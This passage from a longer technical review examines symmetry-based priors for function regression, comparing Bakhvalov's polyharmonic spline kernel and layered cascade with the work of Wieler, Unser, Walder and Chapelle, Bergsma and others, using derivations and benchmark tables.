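k(τ) = ‖τ‖²(ln‖τ‖ − b) + c

with b ≈ 1 − ln ω₀ − γ and c ≈ 1/ω₀², where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The same formula holds for any number of inputs. Its leading term, ‖τ‖² ln‖τ‖, is the kernel of a polyharmonic spline, which engineers and statisticians were already using to fit surfaces.

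### Bakhvalov's numerical example

In Bakhvalov's example the inputs lie mostly between 0 and 10, and ω₀ is 0.001. The longest remaining wave has a period of 6,283, about 600 times the range of the inputs. This gives

b = 1 + 6.9078 − 0.5772 = 7.3305 and c = 1,000,000

Both b and c vary with distance, but Bakhvalov treats them as constants. Between τ = 0 and τ = 10, b changes by 0.0001% and c by 0.005%. The change in c matters more than its percentage suggests, because c drops by τ²/2, which is 50 at τ = 10, while the term τ²(ln τ − b) is only −503 there. Holding c fixed therefore has the same effect as using 7.33 for b when the cut-off implies 7.83.

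The noise variance σ² controls how closely the curve follows the data. Since uᵢ = σ²λᵢ, setting σ² to zero makes the curve pass through every point. Bakhvalov draws one fit with σ² = 0 and one with σ² = 0.625. The table shows what his kernel predicts from three measurements, y = 0, 1 and 0 at x = 0, 1 and 2:

| σ² | Height at x = 0 and x = 2 | Height at x = 1 | Height at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
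| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.57 |
| 0.625 | 0.13 | 0.73 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

As σ² grows, the bend disappears and the fit approaches the least-squares line, which for these points is horizontal at 1/3. The postulates don't determine σ².

The cut-off pulls predictions towards a flat line when the data slope. If three exact measurements at x = 0, 1 and 2 lie on the line y = x, the interpolating curve stays close to the line between the points, but at x = 4 it predicts 3.58 instead of 4. This happens because very long waves look like straight lines within the range of the data, so removing them makes steep lines less probable. Lowering ω₀ weakens the pull only slowly, because b grows with the logarithm of 1/ω₀. Even with ω₀ = 10⁻¹², the prediction at x = 4 is 3.90.

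### Why every version needs a cut-off or an improper prior

Walder and Chapelle prove in *Learning with Transformation Invariant Kernels* (2007) that only trivial ordinary kernels have all of these symmetries, so the infinite integral isn't peculiar to Bakhvalov's method.

Suppose the covariance depends only on the distance r between two inputs, and stretching the inputs only multiplies it by a constant. Then it must be a power law, βr^p, with possibly a separate value a at r = 0. Now take two inputs a distance d apart. The covariance matrix of their heights is

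| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First input | a | βd^p |
| Second input | βd^p | a |

A covariance matrix can't have a negative determinant, so a² − β²d^(2p) must be at least zero for every d. This means the covariance of two heights, βd^p, can't exceed their variance, a, in absolute value. If β isn't zero, a large enough d violates this when p is positive, and a small enough d does when p is negative. So β must be 0.

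When β = 0, the heights at different inputs are independent, and this is the prior that prevents learning. The other exception is p = 0, where the heights at any two different inputs have the same covariance and the function is a random constant, possibly with independent noise added.

Bakhvalov's formula fails the same test at distances beyond e^b, about 1,500 in his example, where it gives a covariance greater than the variance c. He points out that the matrix K can't be inverted when two inputs are exactly e^b apart, but no two inputs are that far apart in a data set that spans 10 units. Before he treats b and c as constants, the kernel with the cut-off is a valid covariance at every distance, but it is no longer scale-invariant because 1/ω₀ is a length.

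### Leaving polynomials free

Walder and Chapelle avoid the problem by placing a weaker condition on the kernel. A conditionally positive definite kernel must give positive variances only to weighted sums of the function's heights that are zero for every polynomial in some chosen set. If the set contains constants and straight lines, the simplest such sum is f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2). Under the kernel τ² ln τ, its variance is 8 ln 2, or about 5.5. The function's level and slope have no finite variance. The prior is therefore improper for straight lines, like the flat prior on a and b in a + bx, but it still makes some bends more probable than others.

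The predictor gains an explicit polynomial. For one input it is

f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ k(xᵢ − x) + β₀ + β₁x, with Σλᵢ = 0 and Σλᵢxᵢ = 0

Under the two conditions, b and c don't matter, because together they add only a constant, which β₀ absorbs. The prediction at x = 4 from the three measurements on the line y = x is now exactly 4. Bakhvalov mentions this standard procedure as an option for exact interpolation.

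Geostatisticians call such processes intrinsic random functions. As Unser explains, Georges Matheron's intrinsic random functions of order k are defined only up to a polynomial of degree k. Bakhvalov correctly places his process in the class of order 1, but wrongly describes its first increments as stationary. The variance of a first increment, f(x + τ) − f(x), grows without limit as ω₀ falls to zero, while the variance of a second increment, such as f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2), stays finite.

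### Splines as Bayesian estimates

Statisticians had reached similar formulas by penalising roughness, with no prior in mind. Silverman (1985), in *Some Aspects of the Spline Smoothing Approach to Non-Parametric Regression Curve Fitting*, traces the basic idea back at least to 1923. The method picks the curve that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + α ∫ f″(x)² dx

The first term measures how far the curve misses the data, and the second measures how much it bends. The solution is a cubic polynomial between each pair of neighbouring inputs, with matching heights, slopes and second derivatives where the pieces meet, and a straight line outside the data. These properties all follow from the choice of penalty. Silverman also shows that, with many measurements, the method acts roughly like a weighted moving average whose width grows with the fourth root of α. An analyst can choose α by cross-validation,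 leaving out one measurement at a time. Silverman prefers to call such a choice "automatic" rather than "objective", because users who trust it blindly may neglect their prior assumptions.

In 1970 George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba connected this method to Bayesian estimation. If the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, the negative log posterior is a sum of squared errors plus a quadratic penalty, so minimising that total maximises the posterior. The weight α corresponds to the noise variance. The penalty on f″ corresponds to a spectral density of ω^(−4), and the prior is the integral of Brownian motion, a continuous random path with independent increments.

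With one input, Bakhvalov's density of ω^(−3) lies between that prior and Brownian motion, whose density is ω^(−2). With two inputs, his kernel is the same as that of the thin-plate spline, which penalises second derivatives in the plane. The two approaches differ again with three inputs, because the penalty on second derivatives implies H = 1/2 while Bakhvalov's postulate still requires H = 1.

The penalty on f″ is zero for straight lines, which leaves open what prior they have. Kimeldorf and Wahba's first result, according to Unser, covered only penalties that are zero only for the zero function. A weaker result holds for the usual splines. If the data come from a fixed but unknown polynomial plus a random function, the spline is the best estimate that is unbiased and linear in the data. In a 1978 paper, Wahba restored a Bayesian interpretation by giving the polynomial's coefficients a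 normal prior and letting its variance grow without limit. The posterior mean then approaches the smoothing spline. The limiting prior is the same flat prior used for the coefficients of a linear model, applied only to the part of the function that the penalty does not constrain.

Unser finds it frustrating that such successful estimators lack a proper prior, and constructs one by fixing the function at the origin. For H between 0 and 1 he requires f(0) = 0, and for H between 1 and 2 he also requires every first derivative to be zero there. In the first case, the covariance between the heights at x and x′ is proportional to

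‖x‖^(2H) + ‖x′‖^(2H) − ‖x − x′‖^(2H)

This is a proper Gaussian process, and it keeps its form under rotations about the origin and under changes of scale. It isn't invariant under shifts, so Walder and Chapelle's theorem doesn't rule it out. The function is certain to be zero at the origin, and its variance increases with distance from there.

Under this prior, the best estimate from noisy data is a spline that meets the same conditions at the origin. If the data are exact and include those conditions, the best estimate is the ordinary interpolating spline. Unser's construction excludes whole-number values of H, so it doesn't cover Bakhvalov's kernel. An analyst who wants a proper prior must therefore give up one of the symmetries and accept either a special length or a special origin.

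### Stretching the inputs and the outputs separately

Bakhvalov's second postulate requires invariance when the inputs and outputs are stretched by the same factor. In most regressions the two have different units, which can be changed independently. Stretching only the outputs by s multiplies the kernel by s², so no Gaussian process with a fixed, non-zero kernel is invariant under it. *Scale invariant process regression* (Wieler, 2022) requires invariance under input and output stretching separately and drops the Gaussian assumption.

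He begins with the joint density of ν heights, f = (f₁, …, f_ν). If it keeps its form when all the heights grow by the factor s, then

p(s·f) = p(f) / s^ν

This fixes how quickly the density falls with distance from zero, but not how it varies with direction. Wieler would have liked to use maximum entropy for that, but he knows of no valid definition of entropy for improper distributions. He takes what he considers the obvious simplest choice, a density that is constant on ellipsoids:

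p(f) = 1 / ‖f‖^ν

For the function's value at a single input, this prior is 1/|f|, which is flat in log |f|, like the usual prior on a noise level. To relate values at different inputs, he applies the same form to the waves that make up the function and has their amplitudes follow a power law in frequency, since any other spectrum would single out a scale. The exponent depends on H, which the analyst must choose.

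The result is close to a Gaussian process whose overall height h is unknown. With a prior proportional to 1/h,

∫ h^(−ν) · exp(−‖f‖²/2h²) dh/h ∝ 1/‖f‖^ν

so Wieler's density is a mixture of Gaussian densities of every height. He notes the resemblance to such a layered model in one dimension, but leaves open whether the two processes are equivalent.

For exact data, the centre of the posterior is again a polyharmonic spline. It combines the powers ‖x − xᵢ‖^(2H) with free polynomials of degree below H. For the measurements 0, 1 and 0 at x = 0, 1 and 2, different values of H give these predictions:

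| H | Kernel, up to sign | Height at x = 0.5 | Height at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | ‖τ‖ | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 (Bakhvalov) | ‖τ‖² ln‖τ‖ | 0.61 | −0.57 |
| 3/2 | ‖τ‖³ | 0.69 | −1.50 |

Wieler excludes whole numbers from his method and considers the logarithmic kernel a mistake, arguing that a logarithm introduces a special scale. That depends on which polynomials are free. Changing the unit of distance adds a multiple of ‖τ‖² to the kernel. If constants and straight lines are both free, the conditions on the λᵢ reduce the extra term to a constant, and the fitted curve doesn't change. If only constants are free, a slope is left over and Wieler's objection holds.

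Because the overall height is unknown, the data now affect the error bars. The posterior at each input is a t distribution with N − N₀ degrees of freedom, where N is the number of measurements and N₀ the number of free polynomial terms. With H = 3/2, N₀ is 2 for one input variable and 11 for ten. The width of the distribution is proportional to how much the fitted spline bends, so multiplying every measurement by ten makes the intervals ten times as wide. Three measurements of a curve with H = 3/2 leave one degree of freedom, and in the example the 95% interval at x = 3 runs from about −26 to 23.

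Noise in the data causes a more serious problem. Wieler's density integrates to infinity near functions that are exactly polynomials, and noisy measurements never rule those functions out. Strictly speaking, all the posterior probability then lies on the polynomials, and the method reduces to fitting a line or a low-degree curve. The prior 1/τ on the spread of a group of coefficients fails near zero for the same reason. Wieler says that the problem needs more work.

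He computes the posterior mean by random sampling. On typical data the sampler never reaches the troublesome region, so the reported fits reflect only the part of the posterior that it explores. For an unknown noise level σ, he adds a prior proportional to 1/σ, which has the same flaw near zero noise. With a Gaussian process, the most probable function is also the posterior mean, but here he finds that the most probable function is much too smooth and has to use the mean instead.

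### Keeping only shifts and rotations

Benning drops the scale symmetry altogether. He argues that someone with no information can reasonably treat all positions and directions alike, and he therefore presents stationary, isotropic Gaussian functions as a "zero-knowledge prior". These assumptions leave a whole family of priors, as he acknowledges. The mean can be any constant, and the covariance can be any valid function of distance. If it must remain valid however many inputs there are, it has to be a mixture of bell-shaped kernels,

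k(r) = ∫ exp(−s²r²/2) μ(ds)

where μ can be any finite distribution of weights over the inverse widths s. Putting all the weight on one value gives the popular squared-exponential kernel, which also results from blurring white noise with a bell-shaped window. The width of the window then sets the length scale. Shifts and rotations give no reason to prefer one width over another, so the analyst has to choose it or estimate it from the data.

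### Maximum entropy and I-priors

Bergsma (2018), in *Regression with I-priors*, uses maximum entropy where Bakhvalov and Wieler use scale symmetry. The analyst chooses a space of functions, described by a kernel h, and a prior guess f₀, often zero. Bergsma splits every function in the space into a weighted sum of the functions h(x, xᵢ) centred on the observed inputs and a remainder that is zero at every observed input. The data contain no information about the remainder, so he argues that an objective prior should fix it at its value in the prior guess, where it stays after the data arrive.

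For the first part, he maximises entropy while holding the size of the departure from f₀ fixed. Entropy on a continuum requires a measure of volume, which Jaynes had to supply from outside, and Bergsma takes it from the Fisher information. With independent noise of variance σ², the result is

f(x) = f₀(x) + λ Σᵢ h(x, xᵢ)wᵢ

where the wᵢ are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1/σ², and λ sets the overall scale. He calls this an I-prior, after the I in information. Its covariance is proportional to the Fisher information, while Zellner's g-prior uses the inverse. For a line through the origin, βx, the I-prior variance of β is proportional to Σxᵢ² and the g-prior variance to 1/Σxᵢ². Under the I-prior, the quantities that the data measure well get the widest priors, and the rest stay close to the guess.

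Bergsma uses I-priors partly because draws from the usual Gaussian process prior can be too rough. The covariance of that prior is the kernel h of the function space, and if the space is infinite-dimensional, a draw falls outside it with probability one. When h is the kernel of Brownian motion, for example, the draws are jagged, although the functions in the space are much smoother. Draws from the I-prior always belong to the space. With the Brownian motion kernel, the I-prior estimate is close to a cubic smoothing spline, because the penalty is a sum of squared changes in slope from one interval between measurements to the next. The choice of h still determines which functions count as smooth. The I-prior also depends on where the measurements are, as a prior from Jeffreys' rule does.

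## What the symmetries leave undecided, and how the fits perform

Bakhvalov's spline fit depends on the exponent chosen in his scaling postulate and on which quantities the analyst uses as inputs. Yet he presents the spline as the natural prior for someone who knows nothing about the function, with a kernel that follows from symmetry alone.

### The smoothness exponent

Bakhvalov's scaling postulate stretches a function by the same factor s in both directions. If the height grows by s^H instead, for some positive number H, the same derivation with n inputs gives

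S(ω) ∝ ‖ω‖^(−(n+2H))

and Bakhvalov's kernel is the case H = 1. Other values are available too: Unser constructs a Gaussian process for every H that isn't a whole number. With one input, H = 1/2 joins neighbouring measurements with straight lines, and H = 3/2 gives a cubic spline.

The exponent H determines how much a function bends over long distances compared with short ones. The typical size of the bend f(0) − 2f(d) + f(2d) is proportional to d^H. When d quadruples, the typical bend doubles for H = 1/2, quadruples for H = 1, and grows eightfold for H = 3/2.

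Bakhvalov defends the postulate by saying that laws linking x and y should keep the same form when the units change. Stretching both axes equally makes sense for the height of land at each point on a map, since switching from metres to feet would normally change the units of both height and horizontal distance. It makes less sense for a child's weight as a function of age, because switching from years to months multiplies the ages by 12 but leaves the weights unchanged.

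Wieler's prior allows the units of the inputs and outputs to change separately, but this doesn't determine H either. Stretching the inputs by s has the same effect as multiplying the overall height h of the random function by s^(−H), and a prior proportional to 1/h keeps its form under that multiplication whatever H is.

Wieler leaves H as an explicit assumption about how many derivatives the function has. For H between 0 and 1, the random functions are continuous but not differentiable. Between 1 and 2 they have one continuous derivative, and between 2 and 3 they have two. He suggests H = 3/2 as a default. Bakhvalov cites this work as independent support, arguing that two very different approaches converge on the same kernel. Both arrive at polyharmonic splines, but Wieler excludes H = 1, the case that gives Bakhvalov's kernel.

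Bakhvalov also argues that using a kernel whose spectral density falls very quickly, such as the squared-exponential kernel, means assuming without evidence that the function has little fine detail. Choosing any value of H involves a similar assumption. With one input, a tenfold increase in frequency reduces the density by a factor of 100 for H = 1/2, 1,000 for H = 1 and 10,000 for H = 3/2. The argument counts against a length scale, but it gives no reason to choose H = 1.

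### The dispute about the logarithm

Wieler objects to H = 1 because the logarithm in its kernel, τ² ln τ, seems to need a special unit of length. A free constant and slope remove that dependence, as a short calculation confirms. If every distance becomes c times as large, the kernel becomes

c² (τ² ln τ + τ² ln c)

The analyst can offset the factor c² by adjusting the noise variance. Summed over the data points with their coefficients λᵢ, the second term adds to the fitted curve

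ln c · ( x² Σλᵢ − 2x Σλᵢxᵢ + Σλᵢxᵢ² )

The conditions Σλᵢ = 0 and Σλᵢxᵢ = 0 make the first two parts zero, and the free constant absorbs the third. The same calculation works with several inputs, because ‖x − xᵢ‖² expands in the same way. Walder and Chapelle similarly remark that when a thin-plate kernel contains a logarithm, a proof of its scaling behaviour has to use the polynomial conditions.

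Wieler's second objection is that his construction fails when H is a whole number. He builds his functions from weighted sums of kernels, with weights chosen to keep the sum's roughness finite. The failure comes from the variance of a weighted sum Σλᵢf(xᵢ), which is an integral over frequencies. If only Σλᵢ = 0, a very long wave contributes to the sum in proportion to ω. For H = 1, squaring this contribution and multiplying by the spectral density ω^(−3) gives 1/ω, whose integral near zero is infinite. If Σλᵢxᵢ = 0 as well, the contribution is proportional to ω², the product is proportional to ω, and the integral is finite. Wieler's rule frees only polynomials of degree below H, which for H = 1 means constants, so freeing the slope too removes the difficulty.

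The logarithmic kernel is also the limit of kernels that Wieler accepts. For H = 1.01,

|τ|^2.02 ≈ τ² + 0.02 τ² ln τ

and with a free constant and slope, the τ² term again adds only a constant. What remains is a multiple of τ² ln τ. For measurements of 0, 1 and 0 at x = 0, 1 and 2, the predicted height at x = 3 is −0.55 for H = 0.99, −0.57 for the logarithmic kernel and −0.58 for H = 1.01.

Wieler's objection does apply to the formula that Bakhvalov uses in practice, τ²(ln τ − b) + c, which has no free polynomial. The value of b depends on the cut-off frequency, and a tenfold change in the unit of x is equivalent to changing b by ln 10, about 2.3. The earlier example had three exact measurements on the line y = x. If the inputs are recorded as 0, 10 and 20 instead of 0, 1 and 2, and the cut-off stays the same, the prediction at the original x = 4 falls from 3.58 to 3.36.

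### Which inputs, and in which units

The symmetries cover shifting, rotating and uniformly stretching the inputs, but not replacing an input with its logarithm. Suppose there are two exact measurements, y = 0 at x = 1 and y = 1 at x = 100. With H = 1/2 the fit between them is a straight line, so the prediction at x = 10 is 9/99, or about 0.09. An analyst who uses log x as the input also gets a straight line, but x = 10 is now halfway between the two measurements, so the prediction is 0.5. Both analysts satisfy every symmetry in their own coordinates. Similar choices of axis affected the priors on exponential curves.

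With so few data, good error bars would at least show that neither prediction is very reliable. Under Wieler's prior, the 95% interval at x = 10 runs from about −3.6 to 3.7 with x as the input, and from about −5.9 to 6.9 with log x. The two predictions also disagree less when the measurements are closer together. Between measurements at 9 and 11, for example, the point x = 10 is 50% of the way along in x and 52.5% in log x.

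Extrapolation, however, depends on the choice of coordinate. If the slope is free, as it is for H = 3/2, the measurements at 1 and 100 determine a straight line in each coordinate, and the height at x = 1,000 is 10.1 in one and 1.5 in the other. More measurements between 1 and 100 could show which coordinate makes the function straighter, but each analyst would still extend the curve in the coordinate they started with.

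Asking for indifference between all coordinates doesn't help. If the prior had to stay the same under every smooth increasing relabelling of a single input, the heights at every pair of inputs would need the same covariance, because some such relabelling moves any pair to any other. The function would then be a random constant, possibly with independent noise added at each input. An analyst who doesn't already believe that the function is constant is left with the prior that makes learning impossible.

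With several inputs, rotation symmetry raises a further problem, because the distance between two points adds squared differences in one input to squared differences in another. For example, suppose one field has an average temperature of 10°C and 1 metre of rain a year, and yields 3 tonnes. Another has 11°C and 2 metres, and yields 5 tonnes. What yield should we expect from a field with 11°C and 1 metre? For H = 1/2 and a free constant, the spline through two points A and B with heights 0 and 1 is

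f(x) = 1/2 + ( ‖x − A‖ − ‖x − B‖ ) / ( 2‖A − B‖ )

With rain in metres, the new field is equally far from the other two, and the prediction is 4 tonnes. With rain in centimetres, the new field is 1 unit from the first field and 100 from the second, and the prediction is 3.01 tonnes.

The usual remedy is to rescale every input to the same range, which Wieler does in his tests. This removes the effect of the original units but makes the result depend on the most extreme values in the sample. If the data also included a field with 11 metres of rain, the rainfall range would be ten times as wide. Interpolating between the first two fields alone would then give 4.90 tonnes, even without using the wet field's yield. Wieler acknowledges that many applications need to weight inputs by their relevance instead of treating all directions alike, and that some need a prior that varies from place to place.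 He leaves both for later work.

### When some inputs are irrelevant

Bakhvalov defends the Gaussian postulate by appealing to maximum entropy and by calling it a technical requirement for writing the random function as a sum of waves. But a non-Gaussian stationary process with finite variance can also be written as a sum of waves, with amplitudes that are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. For such a process, the spline formula gives the best prediction that is linear in the data, but a nonlinear prediction may be more accurate.

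A later paper, Bakhvalov (2025), in *Polyharmonic Spline Packages*, describes a common situation in which the Gaussian postulate fails. Suppose there are two inputs, and we are almost sure that one of them is irrelevant but don't know which. Take a function f₁ that depends only on the first input and a function f₂ that depends only on the second, and consider the mixtures

(1 − k) · f₁(x₁) + k · f₂(x₂)

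The mixture depends on only one input at k = 0 and k = 1, and on both inputs at every other value of k. Our beliefs should therefore peak at both k = 0 and k = 1. A Gaussian prior can't have two peaks, because its density along any such line is a normal curve. If f₁ and f₂ are equally probable under the prior, their average is at least as probable as either.

This is a problem for indifference, because the analyst's beliefs treat the two inputs exactly alike. Wieler's non-Gaussian prior doesn't solve it either, because its density depends only on the function's size, measured by a quadratic formula, so it also has a single peak along the line.

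Bakhvalov's proposed solution is to feed the outputs of several random functions into further random functions. The composite keeps the symmetry under shifts and rotations, but it no longer has to be Gaussian. If an early layer has fewer outputs than inputs, it can discard redundant information before the later layers use it. He argues this qualitatively and doesn't derive the composite's probabilities. His other reason for using layers is practical, since a single spline has one term per example and the computation needed to solve for its coefficients grows with the cube of the number of examples. He considers solving for them infeasible beyond 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

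### Between and beyond the measurements

Bakhvalov says that his spline fits complicated data without oscillating between neighbouring points, unlike splines built on the squared-exponential kernel. The table gives the interpolated heights for a sudden step, which is a hard case for any smooth curve. The data are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 at x = 0 to 5, and the squared-exponential fit uses a length scale of 1 and a prior mean of 1/2.

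| Prior | x = 0.5 | x = 1.5 | x = 7 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H = 1, with free constant and slope | 0.02 | −0.07 | 1.19 | 1.57 |
| H = 3/2 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Squared-exponential | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The spline with H = 1 oscillates about half as much as the squared-exponential fit at x = 1.5, and much less at x = 0.5. Only H = 1/2 avoids oscillation completely, but its fit has a corner at each end of the step.

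The squared-exponential fit returns to its prior mean beyond the data, even though the last three measurements were all 1. Wieler demonstrates the same effect on simulated data with a sharp step. The step forces a Gaussian process to use a very short length scale, so its predictions drift back to the prior mean wherever data are scarce. His own method also overfits there, but less severely. His method reacts more to outliers in the winning speeds of Olympic marathons, where the unusual 1904 race puts a visible kink in his curve but hardly affects the Gaussian process.

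The error bars also differ. For a stationary Gaussian process, their width levels off far from the data, which Wieler considers obviously inappropriate. Under his prior, the width keeps growing. For H = 1/2, it is proportional to the square root of the distance from the last measurement, so going ten times as far makes the error bars 3.2 times as wide. For H = 3/2, going ten times as far makes them about 32 times as wide, once they are far enough from the data. Extrapolations that rely on these intervals therefore depend on the choice of H. Wieler's comparison on real data scores only the predictions and doesn't measure how often the intervals contain the truth.

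His prior also gives infinite weight to functions that are exactly polynomials. Rogers and Beck (2010), in *Resolution and Scale Independent Function Matching*, ran into the same trouble with splines. They compare the fitted curve to a stretched string whose tension λ is unknown, and start from the usual scale-invariant prior, proportional to 1/λ. If R is the curve's roughness and m is the number of coefficients that the penalty affects, averaging over the tension gives a prior density proportional to

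R^(−m/2)

which has the same form as Wieler's prior and is infinite at R = 0. With few data and a penalty on high derivatives, their random sampler could reach such a high tension that the string became a polynomial, and then stay there. They replace R with R + E₀, where E₀ is a small positive constant, and the density at R = 0 becomes finite. They add a similar constant for the noise. But E₀ is a threshold below which the analyst counts a curve as a polynomial, and it has the units of a roughness. The prior is then scale-invariant only for measurements large enough to make E₀ negligible.

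### Comparisons on real data

Walder and Chapelle tested a symmetric kernel on classification, predicting which of two classes an example belongs to. They trained support vector machines with the thin-plate kernel and with the squared-exponential kernel, which they call Gaussian. A support vector machine fits a function meant to be positive on one class and negative on the other, with a penalty on roughness. With the thin-plate kernel, stretching the inputs has the same effect as changing the penalty, so only the penalty needs tuning. The Gaussian kernel also has a length scale to tune.

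The thin-plate and Gaussian kernels were compared on 12 standard data sets with 2 to 60 inputs and between 144 and 3,000 examples. Each data set was split five ways, with four-fifths used for training and the rest for testing, and the tuning parameters were chosen by cross-validation within the training part. Each kernel had the lower error on six data sets. The average error was 14.0% for the thin-plate kernel and 13.9% for the Gaussian. The clearest difference was on a set of image data, where the error was 1.9% for the thin-plate kernel and 3.2% for the Gaussian. On the other 11 sets, the differences were no larger than their standard errors.

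Walder and Chapelle also trained both versions on 7,291 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service and tested them on 2,007 more. The thin-plate kernel misclassified 85 and the Gaussian 88. The thin-plate model doesn't penalize linear functions, and a linear boundary could separate each digit from the others in the training data, so the method would have chosen such a boundary however strongly it penalized other functions. They therefore removed the linear part. Training then took about 17 minutes for the thin-plate kernel and 40 seconds for the Gaussian. Using 1,500 randomly chosen points cut the thin-plate time to 4 minutes, with 88 errors.

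Wieler compared his method with Gaussian processes on seven regression data sets. He tried five values of H and five kernels: the squared-exponential, the rational quadratic, and three from the Matérn family, which has a smoothness exponent like H but also a length scale. The software optimised the length scale and other parameters of each Gaussian process. Wieler's method has no parameter of that kind to tune. The table shows the root-mean-square prediction error from five-fold cross-validation, in the units of each data set:

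| Data set (inputs, examples) | Best Gaussian process | H = 1/2 | H = 1.01 | H = 3/2 | H = 2.01 | H = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathon (1, 27) | 0.219 | 0.235 | 0.215 | 0.227 | 0.556 | 0.861 |
| Diabetes (10, 442) | 54.32 | 54.23 | 54.60 | 54.56 | 54.50 | – |
| Boston (13, 506) | 2.83 | 2.97 | 2.86 | 2.98 | 3.38 | 3.69 |
| Energy efficiency 0 (8, 768) | 0.54 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
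| Energy efficiency 1 (8, 768) | 1.32 | 2.31 | 1.62 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.69 |
| Concrete (8, 1,030) | 5.65 | 5.83 | 5.65 | 5.62 | 5.70 | 30.49 |
| Red wine (11, 1,599) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 1.22 |

With the best version of each method, Wieler's has the lower error on three data sets, the Gaussian process has the lower error on three, and they tie on one. These errors are somewhat optimistic for both methods, because the same errors are used to choose the best version and to score it. A fairer comparison fixes the smoothness in advance. With an exponent of 3/2 for both methods, the Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel has the lower error on five data sets, Wieler's method has the lower error on one, and they tie on one. The differences are mostly small. Wieler considers the most significant result to be that his method works at all without a tuned penalty, and the table supports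 his claim that it does.

He also says that H affects the results only indirectly and not very strongly, but the table shows large differences on some data sets. On the first energy data set, the error is three times as large with H = 1/2 as with H = 5/2, and on the concrete data, it is more than five times as large with H = 5/2 as with H = 3/2. Large values of H also leave more polynomial terms unpenalised. For the 13 inputs of the Boston data, the number of unpenalised coefficients rises from 14 at H = 3/2 to 105 at H = 2.01, which may be one reason for the higher error there.

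Since H = 1.01 gives nearly the same kernel as the logarithm, the table is also an approximate test of Bakhvalov's exponent. Of the five values, H = 1.01 has the lowest error on two data sets, Marathon and Boston. The values 1/2 and 3/2 are also best on two each, and 5/2 is best on one. The best exponent seems to depend on the data, and it often matches the smoothness of the best Matérn kernel.

### The polyharmonic cascade

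*Polyharmonic Cascade* (Bakhvalov, 2025) turns the layered proposal into a working method. Each layer, called a package, computes several splines that share a fixed set of points, and the splines' values at those points are learned. *Initialization of a Polyharmonic Cascade, Launch and Testing* (Bakhvalov, 2025) chooses the points by symmetry. A layer with n inputs has one point at the origin and two on each axis, at distance 1 on either side of the origin, for a total of 2n + 1.

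Training doesn't use ordinary gradient descent, which Bakhvalov found ineffective for the spline coefficients. For each batch of examples, the algorithm approximates the cascade's output as a linear function of small changes Δy in the heights. It then solves a system of linear equations for the changes that minimise

(1/α) · Σ(remaining errors)² + Σ(Δy)²

A larger α makes learning slower. These are the main results on test data:

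| Data | Layers | Heights to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 1.6 million | 98.35% correct |
| MNIST | 5 | 75.7 million | 98.25–98.3% correct |
| MNIST | 100 | 21.3 million | about 98% correct |
| HIGGS | 20 | 21.3 million | AUC 0.884–0.885 |
| Epsilon | 4 | 13,004 | AUC 0.9616 |
| Epsilon | 5 | 32 million | AUC 0.9627 |

MNIST consists of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them for testing. The cascade received each image as a list of 784 pixel values, with no information about which pixels were neighbours. It reached 97% accuracy after one pass through the data. Slower training raised the accuracy of the version with 75.7 million heights above 98.45%. A cascade of 500 layers still learned, but was less accurate.

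HIGGS contains 11 million examples from particle physics with 28 inputs, and Epsilon contains 500,000 examples with 2,000 inputs. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Bakhvalov cites an AUC of 0.964 on Epsilon for CatBoost, a widely used program based on decision trees. The HIGGS results he cites from other papers range from about 0.63 for a decision tree to 0.904 for a neural network that worked on pictures of the events. The studies used different set-ups, so these comparisons are rough, but they show that the cascade is a competent method.

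The HIGGS experiment includes a direct test of the choice of input coordinates. Bakhvalov trained the same cascade twice for 500 passes, first with the original inputs scaled to between −1 and 1, and then after taking logarithms of 13 of the 28 inputs. The logarithms made learning slightly faster for about the first 50 passes. By the end, the AUC was about 0.883 with logarithms and 0.884–0.885 without. The choice made little difference here, but the cascade had enough data (10.5 million training examples) and flexibility (20 layers) to learn its own transformations of the inputs, unlike a single spline fitted to a few hundred measurements.

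It is harder to say how much the symmetry argument contributes to the cascade. Bakhvalov set the kernel's constants to b = 5 and c = 400, but by his formulas, a cut-off that gives b = 5 would make c about 9,500. The training penalty also departs from the derived prior. If K is the matrix of kernel values between a layer's points, that prior would penalise a set of changes Δy in the heights by Δyᵀ K⁻¹ Δy. The algorithm instead uses the plain sum of squares, which treats the heights as independent. None of the reported tests uses a different kernel, such as one with H = 1/2 or 3/2, in the same cascade. The results show that layers of these splines can learn well from large data sets, but not whether H = 1 is a better choice than nearby values.

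## Priors in neural networks and pretrained regression models

A neural network builds its function in layers, as Bakhvalov's cascade does, but from simpler parts. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed curve such as tanh to the total. Large networks often have more weights than data points, and nobody knows in advance what value any weight should have. Bayesian analysts therefore usually give all the weights independent normal priors with mean zero. Although this prior treats the weights alike, it gives some functions much more probability than others, because many settings of the weights can produce one function and only a few can produce another.

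### Counting the weights behind each function

*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* studies how often random inputs to a system produce each possible output. One of its examples is a perceptron, a single unit with seven inputs that are each 0 or 1. The perceptron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant is positive, and 0 otherwise. The seven weights and the constant can each take eight values, from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 1, so there are 8⁸ settings, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to count completely.

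Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, which allows 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. This perceptron can produce at most 16.8 million of them, so assigning equal probability to its settings gives almost every function a probability of zero. The functions it can produce aren't equally probable either. The perceptron outputs 1 for every input whenever the constant is greater than the combined size of all the negative weights. That happens in 511,212 settings, so this one function gets 3% of the probability, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if every function were equally probable.

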